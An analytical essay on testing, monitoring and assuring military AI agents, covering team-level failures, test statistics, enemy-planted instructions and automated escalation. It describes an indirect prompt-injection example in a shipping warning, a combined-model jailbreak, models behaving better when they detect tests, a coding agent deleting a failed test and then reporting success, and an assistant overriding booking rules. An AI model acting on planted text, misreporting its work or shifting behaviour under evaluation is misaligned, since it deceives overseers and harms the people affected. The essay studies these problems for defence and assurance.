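Engineers usually test components first and then focus on how they interact. This saves much work because engineers can specify in advance what passes between components. But AI agents often send each other messages in ordinary language, which they compose as they work, so engineers have no fixed specification to test against.

A planning agent might ask three others to plan supplies, air strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan could be sound on its own, but the supply plan might assume that a brigade is still south of a river while the strike plan assumes that it has crossed. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this contradiction, because it appears only when the plans are combined. Officers drawing up the same plans would have had to talk to each other, and might have noticed it.

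Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers combined two models that each seemed safe. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone, but attackers who used the two together obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time. The attackers chose that combination to cause harm, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary team of agents would fail. But they show that models that seem safe when tested individually may not be safe together.

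The obvious answer is to test the whole team of agents together, but this takes many runs. In a review that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. Testers who compared two such designs using only a few runs of each could mistake chance variation for an improvement.

### Supervising the result

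The last of the eight assumptions is that an operator can step in before harm results. To recall a straying boat, for example, a watch officer needs knowledge, authority and time. An agent that reallocates forces makes more recommendations when more units are moving, so the officer has the least time to review each one during the busiest hours.

Richard and colleagues call supervision the largest gap but mostly leave it unassessed, because measuring it requires experiments on people. Supervision also depends on the other assumptions. An officer can learn how far to trust an agent only if someone has measured its reliability and that reliability lasts until the officer's next watch.

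### How much a clean test record proves

Some simple arithmetic shows how these problems affect a test programme. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to produce a plan, and each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require a chance of about 99.9 per cent at each step.

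This estimate is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. If it repaired half of them before they did any damage, the chance of a sound plan would rise to about 78 per cent. Some mistakes also make no difference to the plan. Still, the calculation shows why testing single steps is not enough. If one step ran 300 times without a failure, testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 times, as with the fighter aircraft's 300 test dives. But a failure rate just under 1 per cent at every step could spoil two plans in five.

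Testers should therefore run whole tasks. Realistic scenarios take a lot of work to write, so a team might write 30 and run each ten times. If the agent passes all 300 runs, the team may again be tempted to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent.

That claim would be justified if the runs were independent, but runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.5. When failures are rare, an agent that fails a scenario once then has roughly an even chance of failing it on another run. A standard survey formula for such clusters divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is approximately three divided by the number of independent successes, so it rises from 1 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

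| Correlation between runs of the same scenario | Equivalent independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

The formula is only a rough guide when failures are rare, and other assumptions about how failures cluster would give different limits. A harder problem is that testers cannot learn the correlation from a perfect record, because it shows only when something fails. They would have to estimate it from an earlier version of the agent or from near misses.

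Running 300 scenarios once each would avoid most of this problem, but it would cost much more and would not show how much the agent's behavior varies within a scenario. A team with a fixed budget would probably do best with many scenarios and two or three runs of each. These limits apply only to situations like those tested.

### Instructions planted by an enemy

Calculations like these also assume that nobody is choosing the agent's inputs to make it fail, but an enemy will do so. A language model receives both its orders and the documents it reads as text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an order. An enemy can exploit this by hiding such sentences in material that an agent is likely to read, which is known as indirect prompt injection.

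Suppose a naval agent reads public warnings to shipping. An enemy publishes a warning about a drifting buoy, with a valid date and position, and adds a final line saying that a certain company's vessels need no further checks. An officer would find this line strange and ignore it. The agent might take it as an order from its commander and leave that company's ships out of its search. Ordinary input checks would not catch the problem, because they test whether a message has the right format and plausible values, and this one does. Officers also fall for false reports, but they rarely mistake text in a report for their commander's orders.

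Developers have made progress against these attacks. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. But an attack that rarely works may still succeed if the enemy can keep trying. If one planted message in 200 worked, and each attempt were independent, an enemy who planted 500 would have about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. An enemy can also study published defences and write attacks that no tester has tried.

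An agent on a closed military network would be harder to attack, because an outsider could not easily plant a message or see whether it had worked. But many of the agents commanders want are meant to read foreign news, captured documents and reports from allies, all of which can carry an enemy's text into the network.

### Models that recognise tests

Current models often recognise when they are being tested and may act differently because of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this recognition was linked to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. As cheema complains, Anthropic did not say how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

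OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed its results substantially. A false description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

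A small experiment on a newer model gave a result closer to the usual fear, that agents behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of runs, down from 34 per cent without it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. The work took a couple of days, this comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may also fit with the OpenAI results, since the added line hinted at what the test measured.

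Test scores could be too high or too low, so a military tester cannot correct them by taking a few points off each one. Military exercises may be especially easy to recognise as tests because they use invented countries and tidy timetables.

### Checks that continue after fielding

One reply is that armed forces do not have to learn everything about an agent before they field it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that control should depend less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Parts of the US military already work this way with ordinary software. Under continuous authorisation, a team that constantly monitors its system's security can release updates without seeking new approval each time. Richard and colleagues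 concede that public documents under-represent such practices, which may already partly meet some of the requirements. Several of the ten narrower claims they propose for agents also rely on evidence from use in the field.

Civilian records of real work can reveal how often agents fail and, if the archive is large, whether an incident was isolated. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in around 2 per cent of them. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. After its four internet incidents, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

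Developers can then revise their risk assessments, as continuous authorisation requires. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, after previously rating it very low. It attributed its greater uncertainty to the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. Richard and colleagues found that current practice detects changes in a system's data better than changes in an agent's behaviour. An approval process that reacts to software updates would miss the agent that treated a guess about a fishing boat as fact. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. A log is also of limited use when the harm is immediate and can't be reversed, as with a missile strike, whereas a programmer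 can restore a deleted test the next morning.

Replacing the model also interrupts the record of its performance. Anthropic published its report on Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and outside researchers were testing its successor by 11 November. A headquarters that adopted each new model within 30 days, as the Pentagon wants to be able to do, might collect about ten weeks of experience with one before the next arrived. Some of that experience would carry over, but finding out how much would require further tests.

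Evidence from service covers only the conditions that happen to occur, which is its most serious limit. An agent that handles 40 tasks a day will complete 300 in just over a week, but in peacetime nearly all of them will be routine. In the first days of a crisis, the same agent may face jammed sensors, deliberate deception and orders unlike any it has received. Staged fielding can provide strong evidence for relying on an agent that plans deliveries or monitors a computer network, because these tasks are frequent and people can undo many of the mistakes. It provides much weaker evidence for relying on an agent that advises on whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack, because a force may have to make that judgment only a few times in a decade.

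## What an assurance case for a military agent would have to show

A force gains operational experience most slowly with the decisions that matter most, so it has to decide in advance what it needs to know about an agent. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, start every assurance case from one top-level claim. The claim is that, within its defined scope, the system will produce the intended results without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Richard and colleagues conclude that published test methods cannot support such a broad claim for an agent. They derive ten narrower claims that testers could support as their methods mature.

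Suppose an army division wants an agent to propose how to reallocate its 40 support units (engineer, maintenance, fuel and medical companies) during an operation. This unit planner reads status reports and updates its proposals every 15 minutes. A staff officer approves or rejects each proposed move. The planner delegates parts of the work to three other agents, which check roads, supplies and unit readiness. The planner and its figures are invented.

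| Claim | What it would mean for the unit planner |
|---|---|
| Bounded mission envelope | It proposes moves for the 40 support units, up to a day ahead, and does nothing else |
| Correctness over the trajectory | It reaches its proposals by sound steps |
| Executable constraints | Ordinary software blocks forbidden moves before they take effect |
| Discrimination | Staff can tell a real change in its behaviour from normal variation |
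| Diagnosis | Staff can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | Staff can remove a false belief everywhere it has spread, in time |
| Composition | Testers know how the four agents' joint performance differs from their separate results |
| Interfaces | Testers can see and test the messages between the agents |
| Attribution and propagation | Testers can trace an error to its origin and know how far it spreads |
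| Emergence | Staff notice abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together |

### Stating what the planner may do

The mission envelope is the declared role, conditions and limits within which the division trusts the planner to work. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle, then draw test scenarios from that list.

The division might list five conditions: terrain, weather, radio links, the pace of fighting and the age of unit reports. With three settings for each, there are 243 combinations. A dozen well-chosen scenarios can include every pair of settings. But any three conditions can combine in 27 ways, and a dozen scenarios cover at most 12 of them. If the planner fails only when radios are jammed, reports are old and fighting is fast, the testers could easily miss it. Testing pairs is enough only if failures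 rarely need more than two conditions at once, and Richard and colleagues note that nobody has validated this for agents. In war, jamming, old reports and fast fighting tend to occur together, so the team should add that combination to the tests.

A battlefield is also harder to describe in advance than a road network, because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed. A separate program should therefore check whether the planner is still inside its envelope and suspend it if it is not, for example when a third of the unit reports are more than two hours old.

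### Checking how it reaches a proposal

When an AI agent gets a good result, people may not notice that it used a bad method. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant asked to book gym classes in Australia. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

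Testers can write rules about the unit planner's trajectory, such as requiring the planner to read a unit's newest report before proposing to move that unit. A program can check the log of every run against the rule, however the planner words its answer. This check shows whether the planner opened the report, but not whether it interpreted the report correctly. An expert has to read the run to judge that, which is slow and expensive.

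Many developers instead use a second language model as the judge, giving it written criteria and the log so that it can score the run. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which judges that gathered their own evidence came close to human reliability on software tasks. The other results they cite are worse. In the first expert-labelled benchmark of judges for agent trajectories, none did well across all types of task. Rewording the criteria without changing their meaning altered verdicts. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence what the planner writes could exploit this weakness.

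Judges are still useful for deciding what experts should read. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are bad, and a judge catches 16 of them but also flags 98 good ones. Experts then have 114 flagged runs to read instead of 1,000. But the judge passed four bad runs, so its approval doesn't prove that a run is good, and experts should also read a random sample of the runs it passed.

### Blocking forbidden moves

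Some moves would be so harmful that the division should not rely on the planner to avoid them. Engineers can put a program between the planner and the headquarters' message system to check each proposal against a set of rules. One rule might allow proposals to name only the 40 support units, which would have stopped the agent in the earlier example from moving the unit that screened the main attack. Another might require every brigade to keep a medical company within 30 minutes' drive.

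Engineers can prove some properties of these rules mathematically before fielding, so that the program only has to make a quick comparison each time. However, the rules cover only the part of a commander's intent that someone can state precisely, so engineers cannot write one for "keep the brigades supported". The rules also depend on accurate data. If a database lists a medical company in the wrong place, the program may approve a move that leaves a brigade without one.

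### Noticing, explaining and correcting change

To detect a change in the planner, staff need to know how much it normally varies. Suppose testers run one scenario 200 times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and the planner sends engineers to a river crossing in 120 runs, or 60 per cent. After a month in service, they copy the planner with its accumulated memory and run the scenario 20 more times, and it sends engineers in nine runs, or 45 per cent. If the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If they instead ran the copy 200 times and still got 45 per cent, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 300 times, and they could be confident that the planner had changed.

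Software can also monitor live work, but many monitors compare recent behaviour with a baseline that keeps updating. If the planner's behaviour shifted by one percentage point a week, such a monitor might never raise an alarm, even after 30 weeks. Richard and colleagues therefore want a fixed reference as well. One candidate is a frozen twin, a copy of the planner with the model, settings and memory it had when it passed its tests. Staff give the twin a sample of the same live reports and compare its proposals with the planner's. A growing gap shows that the planner has changed, but not necessarily for the worse, since it may have learned that a bridge is down. The comparison will not reveal a flaw that was present from the start, because it will affect both copies.

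Testers can look for the cause of a change by checking the log for what the planner read and had in memory. They might find a note that the engineer company has lost its bridging equipment. They can replay the run with recorded responses from the planner's tools, so that nothing outside the planner varies, and then replay it many times without the note. If the planner goes back to sending engineers in about 60 per cent of runs, the note caused the change.

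The change was justified only if the equipment is really gone. The planner adapted sensibly if an officer reported the loss, but it has drifted if it inferred the loss from a late report. Replay reproduces only what the recording captured, and testers can trace a memory to its source only if the software labelled the memory with that source when storing it, which developers seldom arrange.

Deleting the note may not remove the false belief, because the supplies agent may have copied it and tomorrow's draft plan may depend on it. If a correction takes 40 minutes to reach every copy, the planner will issue two or three more sets of proposals that may contain the mistake. Researchers have proposed software that tracks which conclusions came from which memory and repairs them, but current designs often work poorly once a belief has spread across several agents. Restoring an older copy of the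 memory is simpler, but it discards everything true the planner has learned since.

### Testing the agents as a team

Testing the planner and its three helpers separately does not show how they will perform together. The best available method is to run the full system through the same scenarios while varying how engineers connect the agents. Studies that Richard and colleagues cite found that the choice of connecting software affected performance about as much as the choice of model. The results no longer apply if the division adds a fifth agent, even one that has passed its own tests.

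Because the agents write to each other in ordinary language, testers can alter the messages and watch the effect. They might change "the fuel company can move by 18:00" to "the fuel company may be able to move by 18:00" and see whether the planner still treats the move as certain. They can also plant faults, such as a fuel figure ten times too high, to see which agent notices and how far the error spreads. Testers can start from a published list of 14 ways teams of agents fail, but they can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. Adding a checking agent at each handover would help with figures in the wrong format, but much less with plausible, false ones.

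The claim about emergence is probably the hardest to support. Emergent behaviour can be welcome, since part of the reason for building a team of agents is to find better plans than any one agent could. One proposed monitor tracks 12 measures of how consistently agents respond, use tools and coordinate, and flags a decline as a warning, but nobody has validated how large a decline should cause concern. For now, the division would have to treat this claim as largely unsupported and keep the planner's authority narrow.

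### Testing the officer and the planner together

None of the ten claims covers whether the officer who approves the moves would catch a bad one. The division can judge officers' trust in the planner only against its measured reliability, so it should test the planner on its own first and then with staff.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends simulations with real operators to measure their workload and improve their displays. It excludes decision aids, but the method would suit them too. A good trial would score the staff without the planner, the planner's unreviewed proposals, and the two together. If the staff alone produced a sound plan 75 per cent of the time, the planner alone 90 per cent, and the two together 82 per cent, the staff would be spoiling good proposals more often than correcting bad ones. The headquarters would then need to change the display, the training or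 the time allowed before counting the staff's approval as a safeguard.

### Protecting its data and tools

The evidence is also worth little if someone has tampered with the planner since the tests. The most detailed official advice on securing agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and partners in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance groups the risks under excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, connections between components, and unclear accountability.

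In one of their examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made the changes. For the unit planner, the minor tool might be a map service. If the planner can write to the system that sends orders, whoever controls the map service might be able to move units. If the planner can only read reports and submit proposals, the attacker can corrupt its proposals but still has to get them past the checking program and the officer.

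The agencies call this principle least privilege, and most of their other advice also limits how far one failure can spread. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and should use only approved versions of approved tools. Permissions that one agent passes to another should expire. Operators should be able to return the system to an earlier version. These measures do not help when an approved sensor, working properly, observes a decoy. The Department of War has ordered its commands to publish catalogues of their data and interfaces. This will make it easier to connect agents to new sources, so the approved list will need constant attention.

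Two parts of the advice are hard to reconcile with military plans. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and NSA (2026) includes the defence sector in the guidance's scope. Moving medical companies during a battle meets neither condition. The agencies also warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. NSA is part of the Department of War, so one part of the department is urging caution about systems that another part wants commanders to have quickly.

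### Suppliers, evaluators and records

The company that supplies the planner's model will replace it, perhaps several times a year. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the January memorandum calls for systems whose components the department can replace at commercial speed and without the main contractor's help. This makes a new model easy to install, but the existing test results are for the previous one.

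The division's contract should therefore require notice of changes and access to each new version for testing before officers use it. It should also let the division keep running the old version after the supplier withdraws it, because otherwise the frozen twin would stop working. The division needs to confirm which version is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend cryptographic proof that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code.

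Hegseth also wants commands to accept each other's authority to operate, the official permission to run software on a military network, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That saves repeated work on matters such as encryption, which differ little between headquarters. Extending this practice to the mission envelope would be a mistake, because the planner's ability to schedule maintenance at a base in Germany is weak evidence of how it would perform on a jammed network in the Pacific.

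The supplier and the headquarters that wants the planner both benefit if it passes its tests, so somebody else should run them. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advised organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to work with independent external auditors. That advice is voluntary, as Johnson points out in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Evaluators also need independent tools. An AI judge built on the same model as the planner may share its blind spots, just as several agents built on one model may all fail for the same reason.

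If the planner contributes to a disaster, an inquiry will need to reconstruct what happened. After the strike on the school in Minab, the public still does not know whether officers saw the alerts about old data on the screen where they approved the target. For each proposal, the division should keep:

- the model version and the contents of the planner's memory
- the source and age of every report it used
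- each tool it called and each action that the checking program blocked
- the screen as the officer saw it, and the officer's decision

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend storing logs where agents cannot write to them and requiring a person to approve any deletion. They acknowledge that logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers struggle to find what matters, and that tools may do some work outside the monitored system. Investigators should give more weight to the record of what the planner did than to the planner's explanation of it, because the two may not match.

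### When the evidence expires

Kapusta and colleagues make approval depend on continued work, with new checks at set intervals or after particular events. Richard and colleagues add that somebody must own whatever uncertainty the tests cannot remove, and that evidence needs defined conditions for expiry. In the division, the chief of staff might own the risk and authorise the planner for 90 days at a time. The triggers for new tests could look like this:

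| Event | What testers repeat | What the planner may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All scenarios and the trial with staff | Keep working with the old model |
| Engineers add an agent or tool | Tests of the whole team | Work without the addition |
| The division moves to a new region | Scenarios for the new conditions | Propose moves only for units in the rear |
| Its behaviour leaves the normal range | Replay and diagnosis | Make proposals that two officers check |
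| The checking program stops a serious breach | An investigation of the near-miss | Nothing until investigators find the cause |
| 90 days pass | A fresh sample of scenarios | Nothing unless the owner renews its authority |

NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the planner tries to send an order straight to a fuel company and the checking program stops it, the attempt harms nobody but is still a reason to doubt the earlier tests. The agencies' definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example through a planted instruction, so a division that copied it would need a separate trigger for successful enemy manipulation.

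The thresholds are the weakest part of such a scheme. Richard and colleagues call how much change should prompt a new test a primary unresolved issue. If staff check 20 measures every day, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will get about one false alarm every five days and may start ignoring the alarms. Looser thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more real changes.

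Authority could also lapse during a battle, when switching off the planner might be more dangerous than keeping it on. The owner could then extend the authority in writing for 48 hours. The extension would record who accepted the risk and for how long, but it would not improve the evidence.

Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes in its application for a new device. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they might bring. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. For example, the maker of a heart monitor might retrain its software on new recordings, as long as the retrained software still detects a set share of dangerous rhythms.

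Richard and colleagues suggest such plans for military agents. The division could agree in advance to accept a new model if the planner passed the same scenarios under the same rules. But plans for medical devices cover specific, limited changes, while a new language model can change everything the planner does. Unlike a heart monitor, the planner also has to work against adversaries who try to deceive it. And the Food and Drug Administration can turn a manufacturer down, whereas the military officials who would approve the planner answer to the secretary who has ordered them to move fast.

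### The objection from speed

In the January memorandum, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that they must treat adoption rates as "decisive variables". The argument for speed is serious. If a rival's staff uses agents to replan in minutes and the division's staff takes hours, the division may lose soldiers while it waits for test results. A six-month assurance case could also end in approval of a model that its supplier has already replaced with a better one. The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that assurance cases can take a lot of time and resources.

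Kapusta and colleagues reply that many AI projects have been slow to enter service because of uncertainty about requirements, testing and approval. They expect their framework to speed up fielding mainly by making requirements clear and consistent. Narrow claims also make repeat tests fairly quick. If the division has 300 scenarios and runs each three times at 20 minutes a run, it needs 300 hours of computing, or 15 hours with 20 copies running at once. If a judge flags a tenth of the runs and each takes an expert half an hour to review, two experts can review them all in about three days. Even with a week-long trial with staff, the division could test a replacement model within the Pentagon's 30 days. The first assurance case would take much longer, because somebody has to write the scenarios and the rules.

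Failures also cause delays. If the planner sends fuel to the wrong brigade in its first week, officers may refuse to use it, and the division will have to fix the software and regain the officers' trust. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning rather than on figures from military agents.

The reply is convincing for claims that testers can already support, such as the envelope, the blocking rules and normal variation. It is much weaker for emergence and for correcting beliefs that have spread, where mature methods may be years away. A commander who insisted on full evidence for all ten claims might never field the planner. The division could instead limit the planner's authority according to the gaps in the evidence, starting with support units and requiring an officer to approve every move. In a desperate situation, the owner might reasonably accept more risk.

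The Pentagon already requires monthly reports on how quickly its main AI projects deploy, according to Holland & Knight. Those reports could also include the number of agents in service whose assurance evidence has expired.

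## How fast automated systems could turn an incident into a war

Even a complete assurance case covers only one side's systems. Rival states don't share their military software, so neither can find out in peacetime how its drones, sensors and agents would react to the other's. The two sides' systems would first interact in a crisis, and some researchers fear that their reactions to each other could escalate it into a war before anyone understood what was happening.

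### Three kinds of escalation

Writers on the subject, including SIPRI, usually classify escalation as deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends to intensify or widen a conflict. A government that sends a swarm of autonomous drones to attack an airfield deep in enemy territory, knowing that this will widen the war, has escalated deliberately, however much of the attack is automated.

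Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the other side to see the act as a serious escalation. SIPRI gives the example of a state that uses AI to launch a cyberattack on a space system. The attacker may want only to hamper the enemy's conventional forces, but if the system also supports nuclear forces, the enemy may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Such overlaps already exist. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

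Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act that caused it. The second Patriot shootdown of a friendly aircraft in 2003 shows how an automated system can produce such an act. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, explains that Patriot crews had kept their batteries on standby after the first shootdown. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the screen, the operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired, and the interceptor hit an American Hornet fighter jet.

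The incident did not escalate because the pilot and the crew were on the same side. If the aircraft had belonged to a neighbouring state already close to war, its government would have had to decide whether to believe that the shot was a mistake. The target of an attack can rarely tell what the attacker intended, so it may deliberately retaliate for an accident.

### Crisis stability and the value of time

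A crisis is stable if neither side sees an advantage in striking first. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes a definition that the US Office of Technology Assessment wrote for nuclear weapons in 1985. By that definition, a weapon is destabilising if it adds significant incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly before there is time to collect reliable information and weigh the options.

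Suppose two hostile states each keep 100 missile launchers near a shared border. A state that strikes first will lose 20 launchers in the fighting that follows, while a state that is struck first will lose 60. If launchers were all that mattered, a state should strike once it thought the chance of being attacked was more than one in three, because a one-in-three chance of losing 60 launchers means an expected loss of 20.

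Now suppose the state would have an hour's warning, enough to scatter its launchers and reduce the loss from 60 to 30. It should then wait unless it thinks an attack is more than two-thirds likely. Its staff could also use the hour to find out whether the attack is real. Faster weapons eliminate that warning time, so striking first looks sensible on a weaker suspicion.

Real governments also consider the deaths and the cost of a war, so they would demand much stronger evidence than this. But each knows the other is making a similar calculation and may fear that the other is about to act on it, so both can come to expect an attack even though neither wants to attack.

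Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that fast conventional fighting could add to nuclear danger, because leaders may worry about losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They could plan to launch on warning (before the enemy's missiles land) or give lower commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his point that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

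Horowitz thinks the danger depends mainly on how confident a state is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A confident state can wait and has little reason to take risks with automation. AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough for a disarming attack, since a launcher can move while the strike is on its way and monitoring the oceans would take a huge number of sensors. Scharre agrees that such an attack is very unlikely to work, but a government could still fear one and build more missiles or prepare to fire sooner.

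### The argument from speed

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for fighting between machines that escalates faster than people can control. The name comes from flash crashes, sudden collapses in financial markets where much of the trading is automatic. Regulators have given those markets circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too fast, but battlefields have none, as Scharre pointed out in an article for which CNAS (2018) published a summary. Altmann and Sauer make the fullest version of the argument, and Horowitz discusses it along with the objections. It has four premises:

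1. Automated systems on both sides act faster than people can assess what is happening.
2. Each side's systems may read the other's response as an attack.
3. Each response tends to be stronger than the act that provoked it.
4. People cannot stop the exchange in time.

If all four hold, a small incident could grow into a war that neither government chose.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a severe political crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and a swarm that reacts too late may be destroyed. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden movement by the other swarm or a simple malfunction could start an exchange of fire.

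One explanation for why states would accept the risk of automated systems turning an incident into a war is competition. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that it might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more.

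### A model of amplification

A simple model with invented figures shows how much depends on the third premise. Two groups of armed boats face each other, and each group's software answers whatever it perceives with a response a fixed number of times as strong. A round trip is one response from each side.

If each side responds at 1.2 times the intensity it perceives, the intensity grows about sixfold over five round trips (1.2 to the power of 10). An incident that began with ten shots would by then draw a single response of 62 shots. If each side responds at 0.9 times the intensity it perceives, the intensity falls to about a third of where it started.

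| First side's multiplier | Second side's multiplier | Intensity after five round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 times the original |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 times |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 times |

The exchange grows only if the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. A restrained side can therefore calm an exchange even when the other overreacts, as the last row shows. But two restrained sides can also escalate if their sensors overstate attacks. If both programs aim to match the level of each attack but overestimate it by 20 per cent, the result is the same as in the first row, even though neither program contains an instruction to escalate.

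The length of a round trip doesn't affect these figures, but it determines whether anyone can intervene. Suppose a duty officer needs ten minutes to understand the situation and order a halt. If a round trip takes four seconds, the first five are over in 20 seconds, and there is time for 150 before the officer gives the order, though the boats would probably have run out of ammunition long before then. If a round trip takes three hours, the officer can stop the exchange before the first round trip is complete.

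A slow exchange can still escalate if nobody is watching. Altmann and Sauer mention a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011 because two sellers' programs each set their price based on the other's. The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed it, worked out that one program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just under the first's. Starting from $100, the price would take about 52 rounds to get that high, or more than seven weeks at one round a day, and either seller could have stopped it at any time.

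The model is too simple in treating the multiplier as fixed. Real forces run out of weapons, and their commanders can cap any automatic response, so the multiplier would soon change.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of programs driving one another to extremes in minutes comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, then recovered most of the loss.

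Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the American regulators' account. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, then passed them rapidly among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

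At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the contract had regained nearly all its value.

People still argue about who was to blame. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, replied that the fund accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest part of the fall. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, which matters more for the argument about war than the cause of the crash. A market can evidently collapse while many of the programs in it are behaving as usual, and testing each program for malfunctions would not have revealed the danger.

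The crash differs most from war in how it ended. The exchange could stop everybody at once because everybody traded through it, but war, as CNAS notes, has no arbiter who can call "time out". Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way the exchanges cancelled trades made at absurd prices after the crash.

Even with an arbiter, not all of the stock market's safeguards worked during the flash crash. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* explains that the market-wide circuit breakers, in place since 1988, did not trip that day. Their lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall, which regulators later reduced to 7. Enemies would have to choose such thresholds without the daily practice that markets get.

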